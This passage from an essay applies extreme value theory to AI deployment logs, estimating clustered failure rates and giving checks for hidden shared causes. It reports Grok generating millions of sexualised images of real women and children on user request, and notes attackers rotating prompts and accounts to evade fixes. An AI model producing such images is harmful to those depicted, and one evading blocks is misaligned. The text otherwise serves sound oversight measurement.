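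Suppose each successful misuse directly inspires m others on average. The mean episode size is then 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), so θ = 1 − m. If the number inspired by each success follows a Poisson distribution, D is 1/(1 − m)². Raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the mean episode size from 2 to 10 and D from 4 to 100. When m is 1 or more, the expected size is infinite, and an episode may grow until the developer blocks the technique or people lose interest. A log from a period when m was 0.5 contains hardly any information about what happens at 0.9, and one widely seen post could raise m by that much.

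Grok had an episode of this sort in the winter of 2025–26. The New York Times (2026) reported that, from late December, users flooded its account with requests to undress or sexualise real photos of women and children. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, put the share at 65%.

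Extreme value theory is not useful at a flag rate of 41%. Even if posts were independent, the probability of five unflagged posts in a row would be only 0.59^5, or about 0.07, so θ(u, 5) would be about 0.07 without any clustering. There is also no obvious way that an episode count from ordinary November traffic could have predicted the flood.

Blocking a technique changes the process too. Attackers who can no longer use one prompt will look for another, so a fall in episodes after a fix may last only until they find one. They can also open new accounts, which makes one campaign look like the work of many unrelated users.

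### When 1/θ is not the mean episode size

Even a stationary log with a well-defined θ can mislead. Smith (1988), in *A counterexample concerning the extremal index*, built a sequence that picks a random level, stays there for a while and then picks a new one. If the level is between m and m + 1, the stay lasts one step with probability 1 − 1/m and m + 1 steps with probability 1/m. The average stay is

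(1 − 1/m) · 1 + (1/m) · (m + 1) = 2

at every level. A sequence of n steps therefore contains about n/2 independent levels, which gives θ = 1/2. But as the threshold rises, the share of long stays tends to zero. In the limit every episode has size 1, and the mean limiting size is 1 instead of 2.

At m = 1,000, 999 episodes in 1,000 consist of a single flagged output, and the other has 1,001, about half of all the flagged outputs. An analyst who observed 100 episodes at this level would have a 90% chance of seeing only isolated failures. Such an analyst would naturally conclude that θ = 1 and would estimate the flag rate at half its true value. D is (m + 3)/2, or about 500.

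Abadi, Freitas and Freitas (2018), in *Dynamical counterexamples regarding the Extremal Index*, explain the example as a mixture of two behaviours, one with θ = 1 and one with θ = 0. On O'Brien's reading, θ is the probability that a flagged output is the last of its episode. Half of the flagged outputs are isolated, so they are always the last, and the other half are in huge episodes and are almost never the last, which gives an average of 1/2. Abadi and colleagues also show that the mean episode size at finite thresholds still converges to 1/θ. The limiting distribution of episode sizes has a different mean because it leaves out the huge episodes.

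A deployment with many isolated failures and a rare catastrophic update would look much the same as this mathematical example. Smith doubted that much could be done about the problem in practice, and that seems right if we have only the log.

If the average stay grows without limit as the level rises, θ is 0. Borovkov and Novak also obtain θ = 0 when episode sizes have an infinite mean. For example, suppose an episode has at least k flagged outputs with probability 1/k. The average size of C observed episodes then grows roughly like log C, so the estimate of θ keeps falling as more data is collected.

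When θ = 0, the limiting chance of a clean log is e^0 = 1, however many flagged outputs the operator expects on average. Almost every log is clean, and the average comes from very rare logs with very many failures. The earlier bound for a clean log, 3/(nθ), becomes infinite, so a clean log puts no upper limit on the flag rate, however many responses it contains.

### Checking a real log

Four checks can catch many of these problems.

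| Check | If the conditions hold | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between episodes, plotted against an exponential distribution | Points lie near a straight line | Too many short gaps and a few far too long |
| Variance of weekly episode counts, divided by the mean | About 1 | Well above 1 |
| θ against window length | Settles at one value | Keeps falling as windows grow |
| θ and episode rate for each release | Agree within sampling error | Rates differ, or the pooled θ is far below every separate one |

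The first check uses the five gaps between episodes in the invented log, which are 9,000, 12,000, 14,000, 21,000 and 30,000. Five exponential gaps with the same mean would average about 3,400, 7,700, 13,500, 22,100 and 39,300 when sorted. The log's gaps are more even than that, and a changing rate would make them less even. In the tenfold example, the standard deviation of the gaps would be 2.2 times their mean, whereas for exponential gaps the two are equal. A spike at one gap length would suggest a different cause, perhaps a scheduled job that sends the same bad prompt every hour. Abadi and colleagues point out that when extremes are periodic, the run length has to cover the longest period.

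The second check needs a reasonable number of episodes per week. If the rate alternates between three and nine episodes a week, the variance is 15 and the mean is 6, so the ratio is 2.5. With 12 weeks of data, a steady rate would give a ratio above 1.8 only about 5% of the time, so the check would probably detect this change. If the rate alternates between 0.3 and 0.9, the ratio is only 1.15, which is too close to 1 to notice. Where traffic varies, the counts should cover equal numbers of responses instead of weeks. The invented log's ten blocks of 10,000 have a ratio of 0.44, which is low but could easily be due to chance.

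The logarithmic blocks estimator is the better choice for checking how θ changes with window length, because the simple blocks estimator falls when separate episodes share a block, even if they have no common cause. In the invented log, the logarithmic estimates tend to rise with block length, so there is no sign of a shared cause, though there are too few of the longest blocks for their estimates to mean much.

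Comparing releases is the most direct check, but θ is a weak basis for the comparison in small logs. With 20 flagged outputs in each release, two K-gaps estimates would have to differ by about 0.3 for the difference to be meaningful. The formal misspecification test cannot replace this comparison, because a rejection does not identify its cause.

A log can pass all four checks and still contain a lasting fault, as the hidden-fault example showed. Detecting such a fault requires several models or deployments.

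### What to do about it

The analyst should record every change to the model, the system prompt and the grader, and estimate the episode rate separately between changes. Splitting a small log leaves few episodes in each part, so it often makes sense to let the rates differ while assuming the same θ for every part. Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent traffic may give better forecasts than a long window. The same is probably true of episode rates, though the error bars will be wider. Outsiders also need to know when changes were made. Engadget reported that xAI began publishing Grok's new system prompt after the July incident, which would let outsiders date at least some of these changes.

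The cautious choice is to group failures at the highest plausible level, merging episodes that may share a user, a prompt or an update, and to see how much the answer changes. In the invented log, merging the three isolated failures leaves four groups of sizes 8, 3, 6 and 3, and the effective number of failures falls only from 3.6 to 3.4. Merging the episodes of eight and six instead lowers it to 400/208, or 1.9. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for common causes among the largest episodes first.

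Every episode in a log comes from the same model, so merging episodes by that shared cause would leave only one group. No formula can produce an error bar from a single group, and a claim about future models therefore needs data from several models.

If user IDs are available, a model of user differences, such as the gamma model, is better than a longer run length. It should be applied after declustering within conversations, so that one bad conversation is not mistaken for a permanently risky user. With few flagged outputs, a bad conversation and a risky user are hard to tell apart and k will be very uncertain, so it helps to report the forecast for several values of k.

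A developer could report shared-cause events separately by publishing the background rate of episodes with a list of incidents, giving the cause, duration, number of flagged outputs and number of people affected for each. Including a large incident in the background rate would make ordinary weeks look worse than they are, but leaving it out of the report would hide what may be most of the harm. If one of a developer's 50 updates in a year went badly wrong, the 95% interval for the chance that the next update will too runs from about 0.05% to 11%.

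A developer could abuse this practice by labelling any embarrassing cluster an incident and removing it from the headline figure. Setting the criteria in advance would help, for instance by requiring an identified change and a replay showing that the failures disappear without it. Publishing the total with incidents included would also help.
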